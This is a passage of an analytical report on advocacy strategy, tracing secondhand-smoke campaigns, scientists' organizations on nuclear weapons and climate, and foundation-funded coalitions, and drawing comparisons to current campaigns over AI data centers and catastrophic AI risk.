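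The Tobacco Institute bought newspaper advertisements attacking Hirayama's statistics. In a memo that July, the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson recorded that an industry scientist in Germany believed that Hirayama was right and that the Institute knew it. But there were also legitimate reasons for doubt. An American Cancer Society study of about 177,000 nonsmoking women, also from 1981, found little or no increase in risk. Some women who call themselves nonsmokers do smoke, and they tend to marry smokers. If 2 percent of the "nonsmoking" wives of smokers secretly smoked, at ten times the normal risk, and none of the other wives did, the smokers' wives would show 1.18 times the risk of the others even if secondhand smoke had no effect.

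In 1986 the National Research Council estimated, from the studies then available, that living with a smoker raised a nonsmoker's risk of lung cancer by about 30 percent. The Surgeon General, C. Everett Koop, concluded the same year that secondhand smoke caused lung cancer in healthy nonsmokers. He also found that putting smokers and nonsmokers in separate parts of the same room, as many restaurants did, reduced exposure without eliminating it.

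The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classified secondhand smoke as a known human carcinogen in an assessment finished in December 1992 and released the next month. The agency estimated that secondhand smoke caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths each year and 150,000 to 300,000 lower respiratory infections in children under 18 months. Pooling eleven American studies, it estimated that wives of smokers had a 19 percent higher risk of lung cancer, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4 to 35 percent. Critics objected that scientists normally use a 95 percent interval, which would have brought the lower end close to zero. The EPA answered that it was testing only for an increase, since nobody thought smoke prevented cancer.

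Tobacco growers and companies sued the EPA. In 1998 a federal judge in North Carolina, William Osteen, threw out the lung cancer chapters, finding that the agency had committed itself to a conclusion before it did the research. An appeals court overturned his ruling in 2002 because he had no power to review an assessment that regulated nobody. No higher court decided whether he was right about the science. But the EPA's conclusion didn't depend only on those eleven studies. Nonsmokers absorb the same carcinogens as smokers, and risk rose with exposure in several countries. By 2006 the Surgeon General put the increase in lung cancer risk at 20 to 30 percent, well below Hirayama's figure for heavy smokers' wives.

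### New allies and city councils

Flight attendants were among the first workers to join the campaign against secondhand smoke. Passengers could ask for a seat in the nonsmoking section, but the crew worked in both sections for hours at a time. Flight attendants testified in Congress, and in July 1987 the House voted 198 to 193 to ban smoking on short domestic flights. The ban covered nearly all domestic flights by 1990. In 1991 Norma Broin, a flight attendant who had never smoked and had lung cancer, brought a class action against the cigarette companies for herself and her colleagues.

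Restaurant workers had an even stronger claim. In 1993 Michael Siegel, a physician, reviewed measurements of indoor air and found that smoke levels were 1.6 to 2 times as high in restaurants as in offices, and 4 to 6 times as high in bars. Parents had the evidence about infections and asthma in small children, and they also disliked eating dinner in smoke. None of these people had to agree that smokers should quit. But the new description had a drawback, because smokers, whom health groups had treated as the victims of cigarettes, were now seen as harming others.

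Cities suited this coalition better than states did. Nonsmokers in California put a statewide measure on the ballot in 1978, but it lost after tobacco companies spent about $6 million against it, and another failed in 1980. Activists then turned to city and county governments, where volunteers could fill a hearing room and council members might know some of them. San Francisco passed an ordinance in 1983 that required employers to satisfy nonsmokers who objected to smoke at work. The companies forced a referendum and heavily outspent the ordinance's supporters, but voters kept it by just over a thousand votes. Each city that passed a law gave others a text to copy and a place where they could check restaurant owners' predictions of ruin.

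Victor Crawford, a former Tobacco Institute lobbyist in Maryland, said in 1995 that health advocates couldn't compete with him in the state legislature, but "on the local level, I couldn't compete with them."

### What the companies did

The tobacco companies first tried to organize smokers to support them. R.J. Reynolds helped smokers set up local rights groups in the 1980s, and in 1993 Philip Morris paid for the National Smokers Alliance, which the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller helped create. The alliance claimed millions of members. These groups gave the companies people to send to hearings, but they had trouble answering a waitress who said she had no choice about breathing smoke at work.

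The companies also followed Roper's advice about science. In 1988 three of them founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which funded studies of other indoor pollutants and of weaknesses in the case against smoke. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on secondhand smoke. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the industry, 29 concluded that secondhand smoke wasn't harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Industry money may have gone to scientists who were already skeptical, but a legislator who read only the articles would still have seen far more doubt than independent reviewers had.

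Preemptive laws, which forbid lower governments to make stricter rules, did the most damage. Lobbyists would offer a state legislature a weak smoking law with a preemption clause attached. Some state health groups accepted because a weak law at least covered everyone, but local activists lost every ordinance they had won and the chance to pass new ones. In 1994 Philip Morris paid for most of the campaign for a California ballot measure that would have cancelled hundreds of local ordinances. Its backers presented it as a tough statewide law, but 71 percent of voters rejected it. At the end of 2004, 19 states still barred local governments from passing stronger smoke-free rules.

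*The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* (Rogers, Levin and Eubanks, 2026) describes a move similar to preemption in Ireland. Objectors to a $1 billion Apple data center in Athenry delayed it in court until Apple gave up in 2018, and the government then used legislation to route large applications past local councils. In the United States, opponents of state AI laws have tried preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have banned enforcement of such laws. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

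### Acting before the evidence

Arizona's law came eight years before Hirayama's article. Ronald Bayer and James Colgrove, in *Science, Politics, and Ideology in the Campaign Against Environmental Tobacco Smoke* (2002), conclude that activists in the 1970s relied on suggestive and incomplete evidence. They also argue that many health professionals wanted smoking bans partly to make cigarettes less acceptable and get smokers to quit, because Americans resist laws meant to protect people from themselves.

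Acting early was defensible. A person with asthma has a good complaint about a smoky office whether or not the smoke also causes cancer, and the first laws restricted smokers only slightly. If the cancer studies had found nothing, separate smoking sections would still have been a reasonable courtesy, though total bans would have been much harder to justify. But campaigners who act early become committed to a result, and are then likely to check welcome findings less carefully than unwelcome ones.

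Helena, Montana, banned smoking in public places and workplaces for six months in 2002. Sargent, Shepard and Glantz reported in 2004 that heart attack admissions at the local hospital fell to 24, from an average of 40 in the same months of other years. Stanton Glantz was also a leading nonsmokers' rights activist. Several studies of other towns also found large drops, and advocates quoted them widely. But counts of about 40 vary by about six by chance alone, and a researcher is more likely to write up a town where admissions fell by 16 than one where they rose.

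Kanaka Shetty and three colleagues checked this with national data in 2011. They found no significant short-term fall in heart attack admissions after American smoking bans, and in samples as small as the earlier ones, large increases were as common as large decreases. In England, where a national ban took effect in 2007, Michelle Sims and colleagues found a 2.4 percent reduction in emergency admissions for heart attacks. That was a worthwhile reduction, about 1,200 fewer admissions in a year, but far smaller than Helena's 40 percent. Many English workplaces were already smoke-free, which explains some of the difference. Siegel, whose restaurant research had helped the campaign, became one of the sharpest critics of its exaggerated claims.

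### Which AI harms move people to act

In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a preregistered randomized trial with 3,467 British adults to find out which of eleven arguments about AI's harms make people willing to act. Environmental damage ranked first. Job losses, the harm people mention most without prompting, ranked much lower, and human extinction ranked last. Anger was more closely linked to willingness to act than fear or anxiety was, according to Rogers and colleagues.

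On the trial's index, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are relative, so 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of readers would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured behavior as well as intentions. If each person read one argument and the groups were equal, about 315 people read each. At a signing rate of 25 percent, two groups could then differ by up to about 7 percentage points by chance. Arguments next to each other in the ranking may therefore not differ in effect, though the gap between first and last is probably too wide to be chance.

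Signing a petition at the end of a survey is also much easier than going to a meeting. The first risk listed in the lab's funding request on Manifund, *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*, is that messages which work in an experiment won't mobilize people outside it. Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for climate protest, recently donated to the lab, and the fund's director co-wrote the article that reports the results and urges foundations to support data center campaigns. This is a reason to want a replication, though it doesn't make the ranking wrong. Campaigners who rely on the winning argument risk repeating the mistake of the heart attack studies if they overstate how much water data centers use.

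As a partial check, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports message tests with 1,063 respondents, in which risks to jobs and to children mobilized people most. The two tests gave different results for jobs, but extinction ranked last in both, and in the smaller one it ranked last in every demographic group.

Extinction would kill people who never used AI, so in one respect it resembles secondhand smoke more than job losses do. Extinction's low ranking suggests that the nonsmokers' campaign needed more than innocent victims to succeed. Nonsmokers could smell the smoke and were angry about it before anyone had counted the lung cancers it caused. Data centers provoke people in a similar way. On July 18, 2026, opponents held protests in 42 states (Reuters, *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States*, 2026).

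### From present harms to catastrophic ones

In tobacco control, protecting third parties also helped smokers, the original victims. Caroline Fichtenberg and Glantz combined 26 studies in 2002 and found that completely smoke-free workplaces reduced the share of employees who smoked by 3.8 percentage points, and that those who kept smoking had about three fewer cigarettes a day. Glantz had an interest in the result, but tobacco companies' own research also found that people smoked less when they couldn't smoke at work. A campaigner who cared only about smokers' health could therefore achieve much of her goal by supporting smoking bans meant to protect waitresses.

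Stopping a data center may not reduce catastrophic risk. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, residents and climate activists defeated a Meta data center in 2022, and the Netherlands then restricted centers above 70 megawatts to two sites. The Dutch rule is stricter than anything GASP won in its first years, but, like the local moratoriums in the United States, it only governs where companies build. When Uruguayans objected to a Google project that would have used 2 million gallons of drinking water a day, the company made it smaller, gave up water cooling, and went ahead. That was a reasonable way to settle a dispute about water. Cigarette companies offered a similar compromise of ventilation and separate sections, but nonsmokers' groups could refuse it because Koop had found that separation wasn't enough to protect nonsmokers.

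Other remedies could address both kinds of harm. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), from a firm that tests political messages, covers six policies, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports, and a "kill switch" for crises. Respondents supported all six whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In an online experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur, negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidies. Advocates might therefore win safety rules without first persuading the public that AI could kill everyone. But people agree to many things in surveys, and these results don't show whether someone who attended a hearing about electricity bills would also attend one about testing models.

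The closest evidence on whether attention to immediate harms crowds out concern about catastrophe comes from a test of the reverse effect. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed stories about existential risk to some of their 10,800 British and American participants, who became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Attention to immediate harms may likewise not reduce concern about catastrophe, though they didn't test this. Organizations have limited money and staff, so a group could also drop an issue that its members still cared about.

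Campaigners could instead warn about catastrophic risk directly, but *Beliefs about the end of humanity* suggests that progress would be slow. Across its five studies in the United States and China, with 2,147 participants, people wanted much more spent on preventing extinction, but thought the chance of extinction would have to be around 30 percent before preventing it should be the top priority. The median American estimate of that chance for this century was 5 percent, and reasoned arguments did little to change how people ranked the issue.

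Warnings from inside the industry may work better. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* describes an Opinium poll from September 2026, taken after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Almost one in four British adults said such warnings had made them use AI less or stop. Thirty-seven percent wanted development of the most powerful systems paused until safeguards improved, and 18 percent wanted it stopped altogether. Using AI less or giving it up resembles quitting smoking after 1964, a private decision that puts no pressure on a legislature.

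Humans First, which coordinated the July protests against data center construction it called "unaccountable", has at least moved from one concern toward the other. But the national AI policy it published in October led it away from the treaty with China that many people who fear extinction want.

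## Scientists' organizations as trusted voices

Stanton Glantz measured the harm from secondhand smoke while campaigning against it, and his Helena study did his side little lasting good. Scientists who joined the movements against nuclear weapons and climate change faced the same conflict between research and campaigning, and they built several kinds of organization to manage it. Coalitions had practical reasons to want scientists involved. A senator who would not meet protesters might meet a physicist who had worked on the bomb. Scientists could tell their allies when a figure on a leaflet was wrong. Many could also visit colleagues in rival countries when diplomats were barely talking.

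### Lobbyists, go-betweens, doctors and assessors

Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the Federation of American Scientists at the end of 1945. Congress was considering a bill that would have let military officers help run atomic energy. Members of the federation went to Washington, explained fission to senators, and got churches, unions and women's groups to write letters against the bill. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge instead. The scientists did not get international control of the atomic bomb, which they wanted most, and the act made atomic secrecy stricter than many of them liked.

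Faculty and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started the Union of Concerned Scientists in 1969 because they objected to military research. The group soon turned to nuclear reactors. At federal hearings that began in 1972, its experts questioned government engineers about whether emergency cooling would work after a pipe broke, and some of the engineers turned out to have doubts too. The union also accepts members who aren't scientists. Their dues help pay its staff, but their membership lets critics question the group's name. The climate skeptic Anthony Watts enrolled his dog in 2011 to make that point.

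The Pugwash Conferences, which were held in private, began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, ran them for many years. Participants came as individuals, but the Soviets needed their government's approval to travel, so officials in Moscow heard what the Americans had said. From 1964, American participants argued that if one country built missile defenses, the other would build more missiles to get past them. The Soviets found this strange at first, and in 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin was still telling President Lyndon Johnson that defensive weapons were moral. Five years later, the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defenses. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives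 the scientists much of the credit. But missile defenses were also expensive and worked badly, and the Americans had started building their own.

Physicians for Social Responsibility, which Boston doctors founded in 1961, appealed to doctors' professional duty. In 1962 its members estimated in the New England Journal of Medicine that a nuclear attack on Boston would leave one able-bodied doctor for about 1,700 injured people. A doctor who worked 20 hours a day and gave each patient ten minutes would need two weeks to see them all once. The members reasoned that doctors had a duty to prevent nuclear war because medicine could not treat its victims.

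In 1980 two cardiologists, Bernard Lown of Harvard and Evgeny Chazov, who treated Leonid Brezhnev, founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a federation. Two years later, American and Soviet doctors discussed the effects of nuclear war on Soviet television. When the federation won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, critics pointed out that Chazov had signed a 1973 letter denouncing the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov. Lown probably would not have got on Soviet television without a partner the Kremlin trusted.

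Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It does no new research but assesses what scientists have published, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line. This makes the summaries slow and cautious, but ministers can't easily dismiss a text that their own delegates accepted. The first report, in 1990, gave negotiators a basis for the climate convention of 1992. Because the panel may not recommend policies, it could not have done the federation's work in 1946. The federation, however, had no way to persuade a hostile government to sign its findings. The panel's caution doesn't prevent every mistake. In 2010 it withdrew a claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035.

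### Nuclear winter

Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the best-known paper on nuclear winter in Science on December 23, 1983. They argued that soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and absorb sunlight, leaving the ground dark and cold. The air above would warm, suppressing the rain that normally washes smoke out, so the soot would stay up for months. In their model, a war of several thousand megatons lowered land temperatures to between −15 and −25 degrees Celsius. Paul Ehrlich and other biologists wrote in the same issue that they could not rule out human extinction.

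The public had heard about the findings nearly eight weeks earlier. On October 30, Sagan, already famous for his television series *Cosmos*, described them in Parade, a Sunday newspaper magazine. The next day, he and his colleagues opened a conference in Washington with the help of a public relations firm, and Soviet scientists joined by satellite. About a hundred scientists had reviewed the work at a closed meeting that April, but many specialists first learned of the findings from the press. Sagan then argued in Foreign Affairs that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level that could trigger the effect, which he put at roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads.

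The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over land, with no oceans or winds. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, used a three-dimensional model in which the oceans supplied heat and rain removed some of the smoke. In 1986 they reported that a large war in summer would cool the northern mid-latitudes by about 10 to 15 degrees, compared with roughly 35 degrees in the earlier model. People began to speak of a "nuclear autumn", which would still have ruined harvests. In 1985 an international scientific committee had concluded that famine could kill more people than the explosions, including many in countries that were not bombed. The milder estimates therefore weakened the claim about extinction much more than the claim about famine.

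Schneider was worried about nuclear war himself, so scientists were checking their own side, as a coalition would hope. But the check came almost three years after the publicity, and opponents of arms control used the revision to call the whole idea propaganda. Sagan made things worse in 1991 by warning that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might damage harvests in South Asia. The smoke did not rise high enough to do so. In 2003 the novelist Michael Crichton cited nuclear winter as a reason to distrust climate models.

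Scientists in general seem to have lost little public confidence. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, about 40 percent of respondents had a great deal of confidence in the scientific community throughout the 1980s. There is also little evidence that the nuclear winter studies affected policy. In 1985 the Pentagon accepted that severe cooling was possible after a nuclear war and used this as another argument for building Reagan's missile shield. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the studies had been a great stimulus to him, but this remark needs the same caution as his praise for the peace movement. Starting in 2007, Alan Robock and other climate scientists revived the stronger estimates with modern models. The dispute is now mostly about how much soot burning cities would produce.

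Sagan could have based his case on the prediction of famine, which held up in the better models. A warhead threshold was much easier to attack, because a small change in the assumptions about smoke would move it.

### Experiments on trust

In a study published in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether scientists lose trust by taking positions. They showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography and one Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson. According to a co-author's article in The Conversation, readers trusted Wilson as much when he called for action on climate change, or for lower emissions from coal plants, as when he described new evidence. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Only about 200 people read each of the six versions of the post, so the experiment could have missed a small loss of trust. The researchers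 did not test partisan statements.

Wilson seems to have suffered for supporting an unpopular remedy. If so, AI researchers who call for a pause have less to fear, at least in Britain, where most adults in the September Opinium poll wanted a pause or a complete stop.

In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (2026), van Sebille, Weel and colleagues gave 996 people in the Netherlands a text about paved gardens by a fictional professor. Readers found him more credible when he told them to remove their tiles than when he only gave the facts, mainly because they thought he cared more about society. But they were no more likely to feel called to act. The article also reviews a 2021 study by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues, in which 74 percent of Americans and 70 percent of Germans wanted climate scientists to advocate specific policies. Advocacy made a scientist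 seem less objective to them, but no less honest. Garden tiles are a mild subject, so people might respond differently to a scientist who wanted to shut down a large industry.

Scientific institutions can lose trust by taking sides in party politics, even when they change few minds about the candidates. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In a study published in 2023, Floyd Jiuyun Zhang told a random part of a sample of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* much less and asked for fewer of its articles on vaccines. They also trusted scientists in general less, though Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, describe that effect as considerably smaller. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed, and Zhang found little evidence that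 the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

Scientists can also report how many of them agree. In a 2024 study, Bojana Većkalov and colleagues tested this with 10,527 people in 27 countries. Participants who read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change estimated the consensus more accurately and became slightly more worried, but their support for public action did not rise. Researchers who favor consensus messages reply that small changes in belief lead to support later, and a single experiment can't rule that out.

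AI researchers couldn't send a united message about extinction because they disagree about the risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes experts as divided between those who put the chance of catastrophe at 2 to 20 percent and those who put it above 90 percent. Others, including Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with two of the most prominent people now warning about AI, think today's methods won't produce human-level intelligence.

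### Witnesses who own shares

Most of the physicists who lobbied Congress in 1946 had finished their work on the bomb and gone back to universities. The government owned what they had built, so they had no shares in it. Because they spoke up, the FBI investigated many members of their federation, and some lost their security clearances. Many of the people who now warn about AI are still building it and own part of the companies that sell it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's systems, left Google in 2023. In remarks reported by Fortune (2026), he said that someone with stock options who wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly would just build a huge computer. He also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as TIME reported. Company heads signed it too, which brought it attention but also gave skeptics a reason to treat it as advertising.

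On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. By that evening, about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's and DeepMind's had signed, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. These percentages rely on rough staff totals from LinkedIn. Senior people were more likely to sign, and the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

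akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved that day, counted 1,134 signers, of whom 267 were anonymous. A journalist or senator can't ask an anonymous signer what he has seen. The company endorsements also lowered the cost of signing, though the anonymous signers may have worried about it anyway. In the mid-1980s, by contrast, several thousand academic scientists pledged to refuse money for Reagan's missile shield. The AI employees promised to give up nothing.

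Soares thought the letter was too soft. If engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, officials would close it at once. Mowshowitz replied that stronger wording would have reduced the number of signatures. Both are probably right. The Future of Life Institute had already made a broader appeal in October 2025, when it called for a prohibition on superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the political left and right. But few of these signatories could describe what was happening inside the companies.

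Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after four months there and several years at OpenAI, and accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation, though he still owned OpenAI shares. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what competition would make it do.

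Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon and gave the extinction estimate that preceded the Opinium poll. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw this as either a blunder or "fear marketing", weeks before a stock offering that could value the company at $2 trillion. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) sets out the critics' case that alarm raises valuations and invites rules that favor the largest firms, but it also reports that people inside the companies were increasingly frightened in private. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalled a former OpenAI engineer who had been certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away. That engineer's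 mistake doesn't refute Coxon, but it lets people discount him, just as Sagan's mistaken forecast about smoke from the Kuwaiti oil fires let people discount Sagan.

The newsletter thinkbigpicture (2026) counted at least 22 elected leaders, mostly Democrats, who answered Coxon within 24 hours with calls for regulation. Six days after Coxon resigned, President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax". Coxon had not endorsed a candidate, but Zhang's experiment suggests that many Republicans will stop listening to the people who give his warning if voters come to see it as Democratic.

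Later that month, Pachocki, Hinton and twenty others published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). In an intelligence explosion, AI systems that do AI research speed up progress so much that years of advances take months or less. Much of the paper's case rests on *r*, the returns to research effort. When AI does all the research, better software adds research labor, but each further improvement is harder to find. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the added labor outweighs the growing difficulty, and fades if *r* is below 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, if nothing else got in the way, the pace would increase tenfold in about a year and a half, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

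The paper is more careful than Sagan was. It says that the data are limited, that a shortage of computing power might prevent the process, and that today's productivity gains are still too small to start it. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, told Axios readers that such an explosion was "far from certain". The paper asks governments to require reports on how much AI research is automated, place auditors in AI companies, prepare ways to limit the pace, and write emergency plans.

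At least four of the 22 authors have company affiliations. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz signed in a personal capacity. Dawn Song is listed only under the University of California, Berkeley, although Mowshowitz listed her in July as a vice president at Meta. She may have left Meta before the paper came out, but readers can't tell. Medical journals ask authors to declare such interests, and AI researchers could easily declare theirs.

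Another author, Yoshua Bengio, chairs the International AI Safety Report, AI's closest equivalent to the IPCC. Climate scientists would probably object if the IPCC's chair wrote policy proposals with an oil company's chief scientist, though the comparison is a little unfair to Bengio because his co-author Pachocki was asking for limits on his own industry.

Doctors who spoke about nuclear war had a license, a code of ethics and a duty to their patients. An AI researcher breaks no professional rule by keeping quiet, and may have signed an agreement not to criticize the company. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees asked the companies to stop enforcing such agreements over safety concerns and to protect people who raise them. The doctors also relied on public knowledge of burns and radiation, which any hospital could check. Thompson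 and Schneider could test Sagan's claim because they had a better climate model and needed nobody's permission to run it. AI companies keep private much of what an outsider would need to estimate *r*, including how they divide research spending between staff and computing. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research done by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August, which readers cannot verify.

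## Foundations as funders and designers of coalitions

The Union of Concerned Scientists can pay some of its staff from members' dues, but most groups that employ lawyers or scientists have needed bigger donors. In the United States, these have often been private foundations, which are charities that make grants funded by their investments. A foundation has no voters or customers to please, so it can support a cause for years before the public notices it. It can also create organizations, pay rival groups to work together, and choose which demands to fund.

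The Rockefeller Archive Center's history of the Ford Foundation's civil rights grants quotes Phillip Mechem, a law professor who warned in 1958 that "the power to pay means power to control". Between 1965 and 1970, grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5 to 40 percent of Ford's domestic spending. The largest went to the National Urban League and the NAACP, both long-established. One Ford officer preferred "rational" and "constructive" programs to "the man in the street".

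In 1986 the sociologists J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert examined whether foundation money had tamed the civil rights movement. They compared newspaper reports of protests with records of grants. Protest came before the outside money, according to a summary of their results in the lecture slides *Organizational Issues* (2014), so foundations can't have started the movement. Jenkins and Eckert argued that foundations channeled it by strengthening professional organizations that sued and lobbied, rather than groups that marched. A foundation can do this just by choosing whom to fund. American tax law encourages the same choice. Since 1969 a private foundation that earmarks a grant for lobbying has had to pay a penalty tax, which makes lawsuits, research and public education safer to support.

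### Ford's environmental lawyers

Around 1970 the Ford Foundation began paying lawyers to do for the environment what the NAACP's legal fund had done for civil rights. Some recent Yale Law School graduates wanted money for an environmental law firm, and so did a group of older New York lawyers. Ford made the two groups merge into the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which began with a Ford grant of $410,000, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of conservative donors.

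Purdy (2018), in *The Long Environmental Justice Movement*, added up the Ford Foundation's grants from its annual reports for the 1970s. NRDC received $3,635,000, the Environmental Defense Fund $1,079,500, a public interest law center in Southern California $1,509,000, and the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund $760,000, for a total of about $7 million. Ford gave more than twice as much, $15.5 million, to Resources for the Future, a research institute. It also considered supporting Environmental Action, the organizing group that grew out of the first Earth Day, but dropped the idea at a late stage.

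The Ford Foundation attached conditions to its legal grants. *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order* (Sabin, 2015) reports that Ford made the Center for Law and Social Policy wait more than a year for funding, until the center had put establishment lawyers on its board. Ford also pressed one of the center's founders to give up either his post in the local Democratic Party or his job. Four eminent lawyers advised Ford on its legal grants, and a Ford official said they helped "tranquilize the doubters". Marian Wright Edelman, who ran a law group for poor families, complained that foundations demanded "nice, respectable boards" and advised others to collect small grants from many donors.

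The Ford Foundation had reasons to be careful. Congress had questioned its president about political grants in 1969, and the next year the Internal Revenue Service refused NRDC a tax exemption. The agency reversed its decision within weeks, after protests from members of Congress, including Gerald Ford, then leader of the House Republicans. Respectable boards probably helped bring about the reversal.

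Sabin credits the groups Ford funded with delaying the Alaskan oil pipeline for more than three years, stopping a Disney resort in the Sierra Nevada and helping to push the pesticide DDT off the American market. NRDC also forced the Environmental Protection Agency to write standards for 65 toxic chemicals and families of chemicals. Purdy doubts that Ford and its respectable boards controlled these organizations, since their early cases were often radical. He thinks Ford had a subtler effect, because lawyers can only ask for what judges might grant, and a law firm treats ordinary people as donors or clients, so its victories don't train anyone to organize a town. According to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, Sabin also argues that suits against projects like the pipeline divided environmentalists from the white working-class voters who wanted the jobs.

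### Tobacco coalitions in every state

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health funder, paid for organizing as well as expertise. From 1994 to 2004 its SmokeLess States program, run by the American Medical Association, spent about $99 million on statewide coalitions, typically of medical societies, health charities and local activists. In its last years, the program concentrated on higher cigarette taxes, smoke-free laws and insurance coverage for treatment to quit smoking. Coalitions had to raise matching funds elsewhere, partly to cover lobbying, which the foundation's money couldn't pay for. This gave the local health charities a financial stake in the coalition's demands.

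In 1996 the foundation also provided most of the starting money, about $20 million, for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids in Washington. Its first president, William Novelli, had co-founded the public relations firm that helped publicize nuclear winter. The campaign's name limited its demand to protecting children. Cigarette companies could defend an adult's right to smoke, but hardly a 14-year-old's, and a legislator from a tobacco state could vote to protect children without condemning his constituents' crop. But a national office could also bargain on behalf of people who had never elected it. In 1997 its chief lawyer joined settlement talks with the companies, and many local activists opposed those talks.

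Coalitions probably helped to decide which cigarette taxes went up and by how much, but they were not the only cause of the decline in smoking. More than thirty states raised their cigarette taxes between 2002 and 2004, and the share of high school students who smoked fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 22 percent in 2003. Legislatures were also short of money after the 2001 recession, and cigarette companies had raised prices sharply to pay for their 1998 settlement with the states.

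Smokers' rights groups noticed that the foundation owned a great deal of stock in Johnson & Johnson, which sold nicotine patches, so it stood to gain a little when smokers tried to quit. This financial interest did not weaken the evidence that smoking is harmful, which long predated the grants.

### The climate bill

By the 2000s, NRDC and the Environmental Defense Fund could negotiate with large corporations as equals. In 2007 they joined companies such as General Electric and Duke Energy in the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). The partnership wanted the government to cap carbon emissions, issue permits for the amount allowed, and let firms trade them. Companies that could cut emissions cheaply would then do so and sell their spare permits to companies with higher costs.

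Several large foundations, including Hewlett, Packard and Doris Duke, commissioned *Design to Win*, a climate strategy published in 2007. It asked philanthropists to increase their climate spending by about $600 million a year and made a carbon price a priority. In 2008 Hewlett pledged $100 million a year for five years to a new foundation, ClimateWorks, to carry out the strategy worldwide. Matthew Nisbet's 2011 report *Climate Shift* counted about $368 million in climate and energy grants from nine foundations between 2008 and 2010, and found that their choices largely followed the plan.

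The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. In the Senate, one compromise after another collapsed, and the Democratic leader gave up in July 2010 without holding a vote. In *Naming the Problem*, Skocpol (2013) blamed the reformers' strategy. She interviewed people on the losing side and compared their campaign with the one for Obama's health care law, which passed in March 2010. Both groups of reformers began preparing years ahead and chose plans that businesses could accept. The climate coalition, USCAP, then concentrated on bargaining among executives and environmental leaders, and later on advertising. Health reformers also built Health Care for America Now, a network of unions and community groups with organizers in the states. One foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies, gave that network more than $25 million. Atlantic was based in Bermuda, so American limits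 on lobbying did not apply to it.

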